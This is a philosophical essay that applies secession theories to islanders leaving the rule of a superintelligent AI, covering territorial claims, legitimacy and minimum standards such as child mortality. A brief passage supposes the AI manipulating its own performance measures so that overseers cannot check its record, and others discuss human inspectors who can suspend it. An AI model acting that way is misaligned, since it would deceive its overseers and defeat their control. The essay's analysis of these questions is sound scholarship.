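Being able to do something does not always give people a right to do it. The philosopher Eric Cavallero made this point against Altman and Wellman with the example of a hospital whose staff can safely remove his tonsils but have no right to do so. Maguire answers that ability gives people an interest in having such a right, and that other people's rights can override this interest. In a secession, the rest of the population may have a right to the land that overrides the seceding group's interest.

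Catala argues in *Secession and Annexation* that Wellman has not dealt with this possibility. Wellman compares a group's freedom to form a state with a person's freedom to drive, which depends on being able to drive safely. Catala replies that someone who can drive a car as well as its owner is not entitled to the car for that reason. If everyone in Vermont moved to Death Valley, they could not take it out of the United States merely because they would govern it decently.

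Catala also uses the annexation argument against Wellman. If protecting rights well were enough to give a group a title to territory, a benevolent annexer would have a title too. Wellman rejects annexation because it violates the self-determination of the people who live there, but this assumes that they already have a valid claim to the place. So he needs to explain how people come to have such a claim, and he cannot do so by appealing to their ability to govern.

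Wellman has since accepted that people have a right not to be displaced from land they occupy without injustice. This gives residents a claim that an annexer lacks. But it does not resolve the case of the Vermonters, who could legally buy houses in Death Valley. Catala thinks the theory can be repaired, and she starts from divorce law. Under community property rules, spouses share what they acquire during the marriage but keep what each owned before it.

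Most islanders would have a strong claim under that rule, provided that their community lived on the island before the system began to govern it. The system has no home there to lose, so any serious rival claim would have to come from people in its other territories, who might have paid for the island's harbour or power station. They could reasonably ask for their money back, but that would hardly entitle them to keep the whole island under AI rule.

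### Rich regions and the people they leave

In Wellman's view, a rich region has the right to vote to secede, but it may still have to help the poorer ones it leaves. If the rest of the country could not function without the region's resources, the region may leave only if it goes on sharing them. Even if the rest could function, the region may still owe it money as a matter of justice, just as a court will often make a wealthy man who divorces a poorer wife support her well above subsistence.

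The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a court can force a former husband to pay, while no international body could make a newly independent state pay. This is a weakness, since a government that has to please its own voters will be tempted to stop paying foreigners. The two sides can reduce the risk by settling what they owe each other before independence. Czechoslovakia's federal parliament did this in 1992, when it divided most federal property between the Czechs and the Slovaks two to one, in line with population. However, both governments wanted an orderly split, and a region leaving against the state's will might refuse such terms.

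A rich region could also threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote. Wellman accepts that a right to secede would give groups more leverage, but he thinks existing democracies are corrupt and that this leverage would improve them. His theory does not permit a group to exploit its compatriots, though he admits some groups might occasionally take advantage of their ability to leave. Under a superintelligent system that nobody could vote out, threatening to leave might be one of the few ways ordinary people could still apply pressure.

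### What the remaining polity would lose

Morris mainly objects that nobody can apply the dual viability condition without knowing which functions a state must perform and how well. For example, Spain would be considerably poorer without Catalonia, Canada would have very little oil without Alberta, and Americans would feel more exposed to attack without Hawaii, but it is unclear whether any of these losses would violate the condition.

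The hitchhiker story gives a partial answer. The functions that matter are those whose absence would put people in danger, so a state that becomes poorer still passes the test unless it can no longer pay for things like courts and police. Spain would pass easily on this reading, but it might not if the basic rights that a state must protect include expensive welfare rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Wellman as vague on whether they do. Morris's complaint is therefore fair, but it matters most in close cases, and the territories that the island would leave behind are probably not a close case.

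An ordinary state's ability to govern depends largely on people and money, so it loses some of that ability when a region leaves with its judges, doctors, soldiers and taxpayers. A superintelligent system would not depend on the islanders' skills. If it governed 50 million people, losing the island's 400,000 would reduce that population by less than one per cent, leaving the system just as intelligent and with slightly fewer people to look after. It could still lose things tied to the place, such as its data centres or an undersea cable. If the other territories could not manage without these, then under Wellman's answer about shared resources the islanders would have to let the system keep using them.

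The remaining polity could also lose people who keep the system in check. If human inspectors had the power to suspend the system and most of them lived on the island, secession would leave the other territories under the same AI with fewer people able to stop it. Even without formal inspectors, the islanders who voted to leave would probably include many of the system's most watchful critics. The other territories could train new inspectors, so this is a reason to delay secession but not to refuse it. Still, it is a loss of political capacity that would not appear in measures of how well the system runs services such as hospitals.

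Apart from such cases, the system's defenders could seldom justify keeping the island by arguing that the other territories needed it, because those territories would still have the system to run their courts, police and hospitals. They would have to argue instead that the islanders could not govern themselves. They might have a strong case, since the islanders would have to replace the system that had done this work for them.

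## The view that only injustice gives a right to leave

Allen Buchanan would deny the islanders a right to secede, however well they could govern, because the system has done them no injustice. His remedial theory treats secession as most people treat revolution, as a last resort that needs a very good reason, since either can get many people killed.

### How a just state keeps its land

Secessionists want land that a state already governs, so they need a stronger claim to it than the state has. In Buchanan's view, a state earns its claim by providing justice to the people who live there. As Hsin-Wen Lee summarizes the idea in *Institutional Morality and the Principle of National Self-Determination*, a state that adequately protects human rights, democracy and justice is entitled to keep all its territory. It follows that a state can lose its claim to territory only through serious injustice.

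Wellman starts from nearly the same view as Buchanan, since he also thinks a state holds territory because of the work it does there, but they disagree about what happens when someone else could do that work too. Buchanan treats a state's hold on a region like a job in the many countries where a firm may not dismiss a competent worker just because someone equally good wants the position. Wellman treats it more like a term of office, because voters may remove a competent government for no reason at all.

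The comparison with elections seems closer, because a state has no interests of its own to protect. But a single district cannot vote the national government out of power in that district only. Buchanan also regards a legitimate state as the guardian of all its citizens, including future generations, and they may all lose something when a region leaves. In *Federalism, Secession, and the Morality of Inclusion* (1995), he describes western Canadians who said that their provinces might leave if Quebec did, so that they could stop supporting the poorer provinces in the east. Buchanan believes that people owe something to their fellow citizens even when they gain nothing from them, so being richer is not by itself a legitimate reason for a region to leave.

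The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the injustices on Buchanan's list with genocide (violation of basic rights), the Soviet seizure of the Baltic republics (unjust annexation), and Slobodan Milošević's destruction of Kosovo's autonomy in 1989 (broken agreements on self-government).

Buchanan has more recently considered adding a state's refusal to negotiate about self-government with a group that has a reasonable claim to it. Michel Seymour went further in *Secession as a Remedial Right* (2007). He argued that nations have a right to govern themselves within the state even if nobody has wronged them, so a state that denies them this right commits an injustice that can justify secession. Each addition brings the remedial theory closer to its rivals. Under Seymour's version, a nation may leave if the state flatly refuses its request for self-government, which is close to the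 nationalist view.

These additions could matter on the island. Buchanan has always preferred self-government within a state to secession, and he argued in 1995 that such self-government is also the more radical demand. Secession only replaces one sovereign state with two, whereas a region that controls its own land, taxes and natural resources limits what sovereignty means. Islanders could ask for human courts and a human tax office while the system kept running defence. If they had a reasonable claim to this and the system refused even to discuss it, they might have a remedial case after all. However, this arrangement would disappoint people who object to any AI rule, since the system would still decide how far the islanders' self-government went.

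### What each rule would encourage

Buchanan also asks how states and separatists would behave if international law adopted each theory. He predicts that if the law let any province leave after a majority vote in a fair referendum, central governments would stop creating self-governing provinces, since any of them could later vote to leave. Governments might also prevent members of a minority from moving into a province where they could become the majority. Separatists would have a motive to crowd into one province, drive out their opponents and then hold the vote. In Kansas before the American Civil War, supporters and opponents of slavery fought to drive each other out of the territory because a vote on slavery was coming.

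A remedial rule encourages states to treat people justly, since a state that does so can count on keeping its territory and one that mistreats people risks losing some. But the rule also gives a secessionist movement a reason to provoke mistreatment, because the movement needs a grievance to gain the right to leave.

Defenders of plebiscitary theories think Buchanan overlooks the good incentives that a right to secede would create. A government that might otherwise ignore a region would have a reason to treat it well if the region could leave, perhaps by granting the self-government that Buchanan expects it to withhold. Few constitutions contain a right to secede, so there is little evidence about which effect would be stronger.

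Lee objects to arguing against a right by pointing to the incentives it creates. If campaigns for gay rights provoked conservatives into passing hostile laws, as some people say they do, campaigners might need to be more careful, but gay people would have the same rights as before. Similarly, a government that suppresses a minority to prevent a referendum is responsible for the suppression. Lee is right that bad reactions to a right don't disprove it, though lawmakers still have to take them into account, as Lee accepts.

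Buchanan's rule is attractive for the islanders because they can do little to control a ruler far more capable than they are. If the system may keep territory only while it treats them justly, it has a reason to go on doing so. Wellman's rule could have the opposite effect, since a system could keep the island by making sure that no islander ever learned to run a court. Both points assume that the system aims to keep territory and respects the law, and neither assumption is certain.

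### When danger cancels the right

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that both theories are partly right, depending on how dangerous a secession would be. Croatia's was extremely dangerous. Croats and Serbs had a history of mass violence, and Serbs in Croatia had vivid memories of massacres during the Second World War. When Croatia declared independence it made no commitment to minority rights, and Serbian leaders who wanted a Greater Serbia easily mobilised the Serbs there for war. Norway's departure from Sweden in 1905 brought months of tension, but none of these conditions were present. It would have been unreasonable for Sweden to demand proof of serious injustice before letting the Norwegians go, but the same demand looks sensible in the Balkans.

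Wellman could say that the Croats had a right to secede but that the need to prevent mass violence outweighed it. The encyclopedia rejects this answer with a short argument:

1. A group has a claim-right to secede only if others have a duty not to stop it.
2. If a secession would probably cause mass violence, and the group is not escaping serious injustice, others have no such duty. They may even have a duty to stop it.
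3. So the group has no right to secede, and there is nothing for the danger to outweigh.

If the danger of war outweighs a group's right to leave without removing it, the state still owes the group something afterwards, such as a serious effort to make a later departure safe. Similarly, when firefighters break down a tenant's door, someone owes her a new one because they overrode her right. If the group had no right to leave, the state owes it nothing.

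The encyclopedia also calls Wellman's position arbitrary. His dual viability condition already makes the right to secede depend on the risk that either resulting state will fail to protect people's rights. A regional war can harm as many people as a failed state can, so Wellman needs to explain why the risk of a failed state cancels the right while the risk of war can only outweigh it.

He has a partial reason to treat the two cases differently. A group that cannot run courts would itself fail the people it governed, whereas war often depends on someone else's decision to start it. If that decision could cancel the right to secede, states could gain by threatening war, as they could on Beran's view. The second step of the argument also infers too much about everyone's duties from the duties of some people. A risk of war may release neighbouring countries from their duty to stand aside, but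 it hardly releases the government that would start the war.

Croatia is a less damaging example for Wellman than it seems, because he requires a seceding group to be willing to protect everyone it would govern, and a government that made no commitment to its Serbian minority arguably failed that requirement. Cases in which the secessionists behave well but outsiders would still suffer are harder for him. The encyclopedia seems right that, in those cases, a theory about two polities leaves out people who matter.

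Wellman could reduce the danger by denying that a right to secede includes a right to fight for it. According to the encyclopedia, most theories of just war accept redressing serious injustice as a reason for using force, but not merely wanting a state of one's own. A group could then have a right to leave but still have to rely on votes, negotiation and patience.

The argument from risk may help the islanders. A system that has never wronged anyone would presumably not attack people for leaving, so the island would be more like Norway than Croatia. In such cases, according to the encyclopedia, the remedial theory is too demanding. Another danger the encyclopedia lists is that a successful secession may encourage others by groups that could not govern themselves. If the system's other territories might follow the island's example unprepared, that would be a reason to agree on clear conditions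 before the first one leaves.

### A moral right without a law

People can have a moral right even if a law recognising it would do harm. A thoughtful fifteen-year-old may deserve a vote as much as many adults do, but a law that let officials decide which teenagers were thoughtful would invite abuse. Similarly, Altman and Wellman believe that groups have a moral right to secede even if they haven't suffered injustice, and that this is some reason for international law to recognise the right. But they suspend judgement on whether it should, because the effects on human rights are very uncertain and could be very large.

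Angell and Huseby also present the plebiscitary theory as an account of a moral right. In *Secession and Political Capacity* they argue that the right extends to groups much smaller than the Scots or the Catalans, and perhaps even to individuals, and they welcome this implication as tolerant. A right this broad is more plausible as a moral right than as a treaty provision.

Buchanan denies that the right to secede can exist apart from institutions. As Lee explains, he thinks that anyone who claims this right is claiming to be a legitimate state, a status that international institutions define. On this view, nobody can settle whether the right exists without asking how those institutions would work if they recognised it. Buchanan's worries about incentives therefore bear on whether there is a moral right to secede, as well as on how cautious the law should be. In 1997, he also required that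 a proposed right have some realistic prospect of being adopted into international law.

That last requirement is a poor test of a moral right, since existing states make international law and are unlikely to vote for their own break-up. Margaret Moore points out that the rights of slaves and women once had no realistic prospect of adoption either.

Buchanan's broader claim applies to only part of what secessionists want. In *A Cosmopolitan Theory of Secession*, Weltman (2018) analyses the right to secede as three powers. A group with this right can impose on others a duty not to interfere while it creates a state, a duty to treat the new state as they must treat any other, and a duty not to annex it. The second duty clearly depends on international institutions. The other two depend on them much less, because people could wrong a community by invading it long before international law existed.

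The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the law could make a similar separation by letting a group reject a state's authority and set up its own government, but withholding recognition until that government gave credible assurances to its minorities. In 1995, Buchanan complained that the European Community and the United States had recognised Slovenia, Croatia and Bosnia without insisting on firm guarantees of this kind.

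International law now accepts only colonial rule, unlawful foreign occupation and something like apartheid as grounds for unilateral secession. The encyclopedia calls this list arbitrary, since other injustices can be just as grave. Some defenders of plebiscitary theories want to go much further and write their whole view into law, with conditions on fair terms, minority rights and a democratic vote. They argue that stability has no value in itself, since a dictatorship can be very stable. They also think a legal right to secede could calm existing conflicts. Many Corsicans and Basques might choose to stay if they were free to go, and separatists could no longer complain that the state was holding people against their will. This is plausible where both sides already settle their disputes peacefully, but it is much less reassuring about places like Yugoslavia.

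### Secession for the sake of global justice

Under the cosmopolitan test Weltman proposes in *A Cosmopolitan Instrumentalist Theory of Secession*, a secession must make the world more just. California could leave the United States without any grievance if it then opened its borders and this made the world fairer. But if its departure would cut off taxes that do more good elsewhere, California would have to stay, even if every Californian wanted to leave. Weltman admits that this is hardly a right at all, because it exists only when using it would make the world more just.

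Weltman defends the view with the example of a region that wants to secede and spend its money on a fancy opera house, while the rest of the state wants to tax the region to save five million foreigners from starvation. If the region may secede, self-determination outweighs justice, which no cosmopolitan can accept. If it must stay, justice outweighs self-determination, and Weltman sees no reason why justice should not outweigh it in every other conflict too.

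The last step does not follow. Saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for lunch, but the promise would still outweigh a slightly better use of the afternoon. Self-determination could likewise matter less than five million lives and still outweigh a small improvement in the world's tax system.

Weltman also accepts that colonialism is not wrong in itself. He thinks colonial rule as countries actually practised it was plainly unjust because of what the colonizers did, not because they were foreign. This is the conclusion that Wellman's argument about annexation was meant to rule out. Weltman acknowledges that some readers will take this conclusion as a reason to reject cosmopolitanism.

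Whether his theory gives the islanders a right to leave depends on which account of justice it is combined with. The philosopher Charles Beitz would ask whether independence would reduce social injustice among the people who leave. If the system runs fairer courts and hospitals than the islanders could, they have no right to go. Onora O'Neill would ask which institutions best protect everyone's freedom, and the islanders could argue that people everywhere are freer if leaving AI rule is a real possibility. On either account, a unanimous vote would not give them a right to leave.

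### Whether AI rule has a claim to the land

Buchanan's theory protects only legitimate states, so anyone who used it to stop the island from seceding would have to show that the system's rule is legitimate. Remedial theorists wrote about human governments. If protecting human rights were enough for legitimacy, a well-behaved AI would easily qualify. But the account of territory that Lee attributes to Buchanan also mentions democracy, and a system that nobody can vote out is not democratic.

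The problem is more fundamental than a lack of elections if Rost is right that government depends on rulers and ruled having comparable minds. Theories of legitimacy also assume this, and nobody noticed because it had always been true. The philosopher John Rawls, for example, thought political power is legitimate only if its holders can justify it with reasons all citizens can assess. A patient citizen can follow even a 200-page court judgment because the judge thinks in much the same way.

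Rost distinguishes two reasons people might be unable to understand an AI's reasoning. It may be opaque, because people lack the tools to read it, or incomprehensible, because no human could follow it even with complete access. Better tools could fix opacity but not incomprehensibility, which Rost expects from any system that governs better precisely because it can think in ways people cannot.

A remedial theorist might reply that results matter more than reasons, just as patients trust surgeons without understanding surgery. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this account, people need only check the authority's record. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of AI government but doubts that people could check the record independently. The system would understand every measure of its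 performance better than its overseers and could influence the results. If it reported that hospital waiting times had halved, the islanders might not be able to tell whether it had treated patients faster or changed who counted as waiting.

This is a limited problem for a theory that makes the right to secede depend on whether a government has been just, because most of the injustices on Buchanan's list are hard to hide. People can notice mass killing or a broken autonomy agreement without following a ruler's reasoning. Rost's doubts apply more to subtler wrongs, such as a health service that slightly but persistently favours one town, and Buchanan might not think these serious enough to justify secession.

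Rost's tests come from democratic and republican theory, so an AI may have been bound to fail them. Rost replies that the tests give varied results for existing institutions. Central banks largely pass the accountability test, while the COMPAS sentencing program partly fails the legitimacy test. The tests can therefore distinguish between such institutions, but this doesn't show that a superintelligent ruler could pass them. Rost allows that someone might build a different theory of legitimacy based on outcomes alone, and concludes that present theories don't address the case because there was never a need to.

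If that is correct, the system's defenders cannot assume that good AI rule has the same claim to territory as a just state. Buchanan requires secessionists to show serious injustice because they have to defeat a state's valid claim to the land. If the system has no such claim, the islanders do not have to show that it wronged them. In the same way, a caretaker who has looked after an empty house well for years cannot keep the family out. The islanders would still need a claim of their own and a government that can take over.

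## Whether the new polity must match AI government or only reach a minimum

Theorists of secession disagree about how well the islanders' new government would have to govern to take over from the system. Some set a fixed minimum that a new state must reach however well anyone else governs. Others set a comparative standard, under which the new state must do at least as well as the one it replaces.

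The choice of standard makes little difference for Scotland, because an independent Scottish government would probably run courts and hospitals about as well as the British one does. It matters much more for the islanders, who could never leave if they had to match a superintelligent system's performance.

### Altman and Wellman's list of rights

Altman and Wellman take their minimum from Articles 3 to 20, 25 and 26 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Articles 3 to 20 cover life and personal security, freedom from slavery and torture, fair trials, privacy, movement, marriage, property, religion, speech and peaceful assembly. Article 25 covers a standard of living adequate for health, including food, housing and medical care, and Article 26 covers education.

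They leave out Article 21, the right to take part in government through genuine elections, because they do not think democracy is a human right. They think a group may choose how to govern itself, and that choosing something other than democracy does not necessarily wrong the members who wanted elections. This helps both sides on the island. The system does not fall below the minimum merely because nobody can vote it out, and the islanders would not have to set up a democracy to leave.

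Altman and Wellman chose these articles because people generally need such protections to live a minimally decent life in modern society. In *Secession and Political Capacity*, Angell and Huseby treat the list as a stand-in for the deeper aim of giving people "sufficient prospects for a decent life".

Most of the articles require restraint more than brilliance. A new government could respect freedom of religion from its first day by leaving worshippers alone. Angell and Huseby expect small states to struggle most with health care and education, which take money, trained staff and organisation. They also complain that Altman and Wellman never specify how good the schools and hospitals have to be.

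Their test case is the Val d'Aran, a Pyrenean valley of about 10,000 people inside Catalonia. Its schools and clinics could hardly rival Catalonia's. But a health service can fall short of the best without violating anyone's right to health care, so Aran might still pass. Nobody can tell whether it would without a definition of "sufficient". Likewise, the islanders' hospitals need not match the system's, but the theory does not specify how much worse they may be.

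### What the comparative standards compare

Philpott bases the right to secede on moral autonomy. According to Pavlović, he requires a seceding state to guarantee its citizens the same rights they had before, and to add others where necessary. Most plebiscitary theorists apply a similar rule to the people left behind, holding that secession should not begin until it is clear that the old state will maintain its remaining citizens' current level of rights. An AI system governing the old state would easily meet this condition.

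Whether the islanders can meet Philpott's condition depends on what it means to keep a right. Suppose the AI system's courts convict one innocent defendant in 10,000 and human judges would convict one in 100. Everybody has the same legal right to a fair trial under both, but the human courts protect it much less reliably. If people keep a right as long as the law still grants it, the islanders can meet the condition by copying the old laws. If the right must also be as secure as before, human courts cannot meet it. Philpott did not need to choose between these readings because he was writing about human states, whose courts are all fallible in much the same way.

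A comparative standard favours the system only if it measures something the system is good at. According to Pavlović, Glaser (2003) argues in *The Right to Secession* that secession is justified if it brings a net gain in democracy across the old and new states together. The islanders would probably meet this standard. Nobody under the system can vote it out, so almost any elected government would make the island more democratic, and the other territories would lose no democracy because they have no vote now.

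Ilya Somin, a law professor, combines the two approaches. *Speaking of secession*, in Maclean's, describes his view that almost any territorial group may secede if its new government meets certain minimal moral criteria, but that the main question is whether that government would be better or worse than the old one. People can still disagree about what makes a government better. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could rate the island's human government above the system even if its hospitals were worse.

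Weltman's cosmopolitan test, the most demanding comparison, hardly leaves a right to secede, because it lets the islanders leave only when leaving is an improvement. Rights normally cover bad choices too. Freedom of speech covers foolish speeches, and the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz hold that a nation can have a right to secede even when it ought not to.

Glaser separates the right to secede from the question of whether a secession is worth choosing, and the comparison with AI government fits better under the second. He thinks would-be secessionists should normally be advised to stay, while leaders of existing states should be advised to let a group go if it meets certain conditions. On the island, an adviser could warn voters that their hospitals will get worse if they leave and, if they vote to leave anyway, tell the people who carry out the system's decisions not to stop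 them. The system's better performance would then be an excellent reason to vote to stay, but not a reason to keep people who voted to leave.

### Whether Wellman also requires a comparison

Wellman is the philosopher most closely associated with a fixed minimum. But Webb reports that Wellman's 2005 book limits the right to secede to groups that would not create a less just or less democratic state, so Wellman seems to have a comparative standard too.

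The idea goes back to *Lincoln on Secession* (Lindsay and Wellman, 2003), an essay about Abraham Lincoln and the American Civil War. Lindsay and Wellman allow a group to leave only if it is able and willing to form a state "at least as just" as the old one. Elsewhere in the essay they are more lenient and rule out only a "substantially less just" state. Wellman's 2005 book chapter of the same title covers the same ten arguments of Lincoln's.

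Lindsay and Wellman do not apply the comparison to everything a government does. Lincoln argued that ordinary southerners would be poorer outside the Union. Lindsay and Wellman reply that southerners were entitled to decide for themselves whether independence was worth the loss. They note that they could probably earn more as investment brokers than as professors, and that nobody thinks this obliges them to change jobs. Similarly, few people objected to the division of Czechoslovakia, although many expected Slovakia to suffer economically.

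Lindsay and Wellman acknowledge that secession, unlike one person's decision to change jobs, can impose losses on people who didn't choose it. Those people have no right to a country that runs as efficiently as possible, but they do have a right to a decent minimum, so a secession that left them in extreme hardship could plausibly be wrong. Lindsay and Wellman therefore compare the new state with the old one on justice, but only require it to meet a fixed minimum of prosperity.

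Worse hospitals could be only a loss, or also an injustice. If the islanders' doctors treat everyone equally but know less than the AI system, the loss looks like the loss of income that Lincoln predicted. If the new government neglects one district's clinic because that district voted to stay, the neglect is an injustice and would count against secession even if the clinic still met the minimum.

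Even on justice, the comparative test does not explain Lindsay and Wellman's own conclusions very well. They deny that the Confederacy had a right to leave because it meant to keep slavery. But the Union also permitted slavery in 1861, and Lincoln had promised not to interfere with it where it existed. They also hold that a North that wanted to secede from the South would have had to stay if that were the only way to end slavery. Yet a North without slavery would have been more just than the old Union, so it would have passed the test easily.

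Both conclusions seem to rest on the idea that slavery is intolerable in any state, whatever came before it. A fixed minimum captures this better than a requirement to match the old state. Angell and Huseby read Altman and Wellman's later version of the theory as requiring only that the dual viability condition be met, so the new state does not have to be as just as the old one.

Lindsay and Wellman also thought Lincoln should have offered to let the South go if it abolished slavery permanently, and that he could fight only if it refused. By the same reasoning, if the system's defenders had a fair complaint about how the island's new government would treat some of its people, they could make fixing the problem a condition of departure. They could refuse outright only if the islanders rejected that condition.

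### When a minimum rises with technology

A minimum that doesn't depend on how well the previous government did can still change over time. Altman and Wellman tie theirs to what people need in modern society, and child mortality shows how much such a minimum can shift. Parrou and Kraus (2026), in *Child mortality fell to a record low. Then progress stalled*, report that more than two in five newborns worldwide died before the age of five in 1800, nearly one in four in 1950, and one in 27 in 2024. A government under which one child in four died would be failing its people badly today, though that rate was close to the world average in 1950. Children are no more fragile now, but vaccines, antibiotics and clean water have become so cheap and familiar that a government has little excuse for not providing them.

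An AI that cut child deaths far below anything people had managed might raise the minimum again. The wording of Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, even seems to require this. It recognises everyone's right to "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health" and requires governments, among other steps, to reduce infant mortality. If "attainable" meant attainable by anyone, a single AI-run hospital system could put every human health service in the world in breach of the treaty.

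The UN committee that monitors the covenant reads the phrase less strictly. In its General Comment No. 14 of 2000, it said the standard takes account of a person's biological and social circumstances and of the state's available resources. Nobody has a right to be healthy, since no government can guarantee that. A poor country that does what it can with little money complies with the treaty even if its hospitals are far worse than Norway's. But the committee also sets a core that every state must provide, including essential medicines and access to health services without discrimination. The covenant thus sets a minimum for all states and a further duty that grows with each state's means.

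The difficult question is whether the system counts as one of the islanders' available resources. A poor country lacks a scanner because it cannot afford one, whereas the islanders would be giving back a system they already have. The committee presumes that deliberate steps backwards violate the right to health unless the state can show that it weighed the alternatives carefully and can justify the step in light of all the rights in the covenant.

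The islanders could reply that Article 1 of the same covenant gives all peoples a right of self-determination. Their case would depend on whether they are a people, which also matters under the nationalist theories. The committee was probably thinking of cuts to health budgets, and it is hard to guess how it would treat a country that gave up better hospitals to govern itself.

There is a strong philosophical reason not to raise the minimum all the way to what an AI can achieve. For Altman and Wellman, the same minimum decides whether existing states are legitimate. If it rose to the level of the best AI, every human government would become illegitimate as soon as anyone built such a system. Denmark's government would lose its legitimacy even though the Danes had changed nothing. Altman and Wellman also think outsiders may use force against an illegitimate state when the likely gain for human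 rights is worth the risk. The higher minimum would then permit a better ruler to take over Portugal, which Wellman's argument about annexation was meant to rule out.

A more reasonable rule would raise the minimum as people gain tools they can use while still governing themselves. If the system discovers a cheap vaccine that any nurse can give, an island that withholds it from its children is negligent, because the island could accept the vaccine and still govern itself. The same goes for a narrow program that spots heart defects on a newborn's scan. An island that gave up all AI would therefore have more trouble excusing its deaths than one that gave up only AI rule. Some islanders would answer that AI rule began with reliance on AI tools. That objection is serious for general-purpose systems that advise ministers, but much less convincing for a program that reads scans.

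### Six more deaths a year

Suppose the island has 4,000 births a year, roughly as many as Iceland, and that under the system 0.5 children in every 1,000 die before their fifth birthday, or two of each year's newborns. That rate of 0.5 is invented, and no country has come close to it. The other rates below are real or nearly so. In Norway, Finland and Japan, a little over two children in every 1,000 die before they turn five, and the United Nations wants every country to reach 25 or fewer by 2030.

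| Rate per 1,000 births | Deaths among 4,000 newborns | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | The system (supposed) |
| 2 | 8 | About the best that human-run states achieve |
| 6.5 | 26 | Roughly the United States |
| 25 | 100 | The UN goal for 2030 |
| 37 | 148 | The world as a whole in 2024 |

If the islanders did as well as the best human-run states, eight children from each year's births would die, compared with two under the system. The islanders would easily meet Altman and Wellman's minimum, since it would be strange to say that children in Norway lack sufficient prospects for a decent life. They would also pass Glaser's test, which measures democracy. They would meet Philpott's condition if a right is only a legal entitlement, but not if it must stay equally secure. Lindsay and Wellman would presumably accept the result as long as the deaths weren't caused by unfair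 treatment of some children. A cosmopolitan who cared only about reducing injustice on the island might well reject it.

Defenders of a comparative standard would say that the existing government would have saved these six children a year, or 150 over 25 years. The islanders would be deliberately making things worse, not just failing to improve them as countries often do, and the children would have no vote.

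A defender of the fixed minimum can accept all of this and still hold that the right to secede remains. A newborn's chance of reaching five would fall from 99.95 per cent to 99.8 per cent, which would still comfortably count as safe by today's standards. Existing countries differ far more. According to UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026), a child in the country with the highest rate is 57 times as likely to die before five as a child in the country with the lowest.

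Child mortality differs widely even among rich countries. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, and at Norway's rate roughly 15,000 fewer of them would die in childhood. Americans have good reason to demand better, but hardly anyone would conclude that this entitles Norway to run American hospitals against the will of American voters.

The system's defenders could reply that Norway does not already run the island's hospitals, while the system does. But suppose the islanders had always governed themselves and lost eight children a year, and the system now offered to take over and save six of those eight. They might be foolish to refuse, but most people would agree that they were entitled to. This choice involves the same two governments and the same numbers of deaths as the secession case. If the islanders may refuse the system but may never leave it, their right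 to govern themselves depends on who happened to be in charge first.

Taking something away can still be worse than never providing it, because people come to rely on it. A child halfway through a course of treatment that only the system can manage has a strong claim to finish it. Such claims are a reason for a slow handover, but they do not justify keeping the island for ever, since most of the children who would die under human government in later decades have not been born and do not yet rely on the system.

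Lindsay and Wellman compare overriding a people's choice with what happened to Dax Cowart, an American whose doctors treated his severe burns against his will. Cowart later said he was happy to be alive, but still insisted that he had had a right to refuse. His case is a good answer to anyone who thinks a better outcome proves that it was right to override someone. It is a poor guide to the six deaths, though, because Cowart refused treatment for himself, while the islanders' vote would affect other people's children. Even parents may not refuse every treatment for a child.

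Since the right to secede is only pro tanto, the six deaths still count against leaving even if the islanders pass the minimum. The comparison between Norway and the United States suggests that six deaths are not enough to defeat the right, though a much larger loss could be. Using the UN goal as the island's minimum would allow 100 deaths, but that goal has to be within reach of very poor countries. UNICEF's *Looking ahead* estimates that almost 8 million young children's lives would be saved if the countries now likely to miss the goal met it on time. On an island as rich as Iceland, 100 deaths would mean that the hospitals had stopped working properly.

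That sort of failure would endanger the children much more than having excellent human doctors instead of a superintelligent one. UNICEF reports that children in fragile and conflict-affected countries are three times as likely to die before age five as children elsewhere. Poverty explains part of the difference, but wars and collapsing governments also close clinics and drive away nurses.

The islanders' minimum standard should therefore allow well under 100 deaths a year, though it need not be as strict as eight. Twenty-six would be a reasonable upper limit. It would put the island about level with the United States, and few people think Americans have lost the right to govern themselves because of their child mortality. Applying such a limit fairly would take several years of records, because deaths vary by chance from year to year. If the average were eight, most years would have between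 three and 14, and an unlucky year under the system could have five.

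## Whether outside help and outside obstruction count in judging capacity

An island of 400,000 people could not make most of its own vaccines or incubators, so how many of its children died would depend partly on outsiders. The system might sell the islanders what they needed, give it to them, refuse to supply it, or stop anyone else from supplying it. Anyone who limits the right to secede to groups able to govern has to decide how much such help or obstruction should count in judging that ability.

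### Incapacity that others cause

In *Secession and Political Capacity*, Angell and Huseby argue that a group keeps its right to secede if unjust treatment by others is the only reason it cannot govern. They first consider whether political capacity requires a strong army, since a government that cannot fight off an invader cannot protect its people's rights. Altman and Wellman hold that a conqueror who stops a capable community from governing itself violates its right to self-determination. A right must exist to be violated, so the community must still have this right after the conquest. Angell and Huseby compare the right to women's right to liberation, which does not depend on men having stopped oppressing them.

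Altman and Wellman also deny that a colonial power can cancel a colony's right to leave by withholding the resources the colony needs to show that it can govern. Angell and Huseby add that, taken literally, the dual viability condition would let a government block any secession by threatening to poison the drinking water of its own citizens in the remaining polity. The AI system could do the same by threatening to close the hospitals in its other territories. Angell and Huseby conclude that such threats should not count.

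The poisoning example is convincing because it shows that, without the rule, a state could profit from its own wrongdoing. The rule is less convincing when the wrongdoer is someone else. Suppose a peaceful country protects a border province from an aggressive empire, and 60 per cent of the province votes to leave even though the empire would then conquer it within weeks. The protecting country has done nothing unjust, and the other 40 per cent would lose its protection against their will. Wellman's own case for coercion rests on dangers like this one. In his example, Antonio could not justify leaving the hitchhiker Bathsheba in Pleasantville by saying that the gangs there were acting unjustly. The empire would violate the province's right by invading, but that does not mean the protecting country must let the province go.

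Angell and Huseby could answer that the province still has a right to leave but that the danger outweighs it, since they are describing a moral right and not what everyone should do all things considered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a grave enough risk removes the right altogether. On either view, the province should wait. A sensible rule would therefore disregard obstruction by the order that wants to keep the territory but still count some dangers from elsewhere.

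Even that exception is hard to make under a cosmopolitan test. Under the test Weltman proposes, a government could apparently remove the right to secede by credibly threatening to ruin itself, because the threat would make secession worse for the world.

### Capacity that a polity buys or shares

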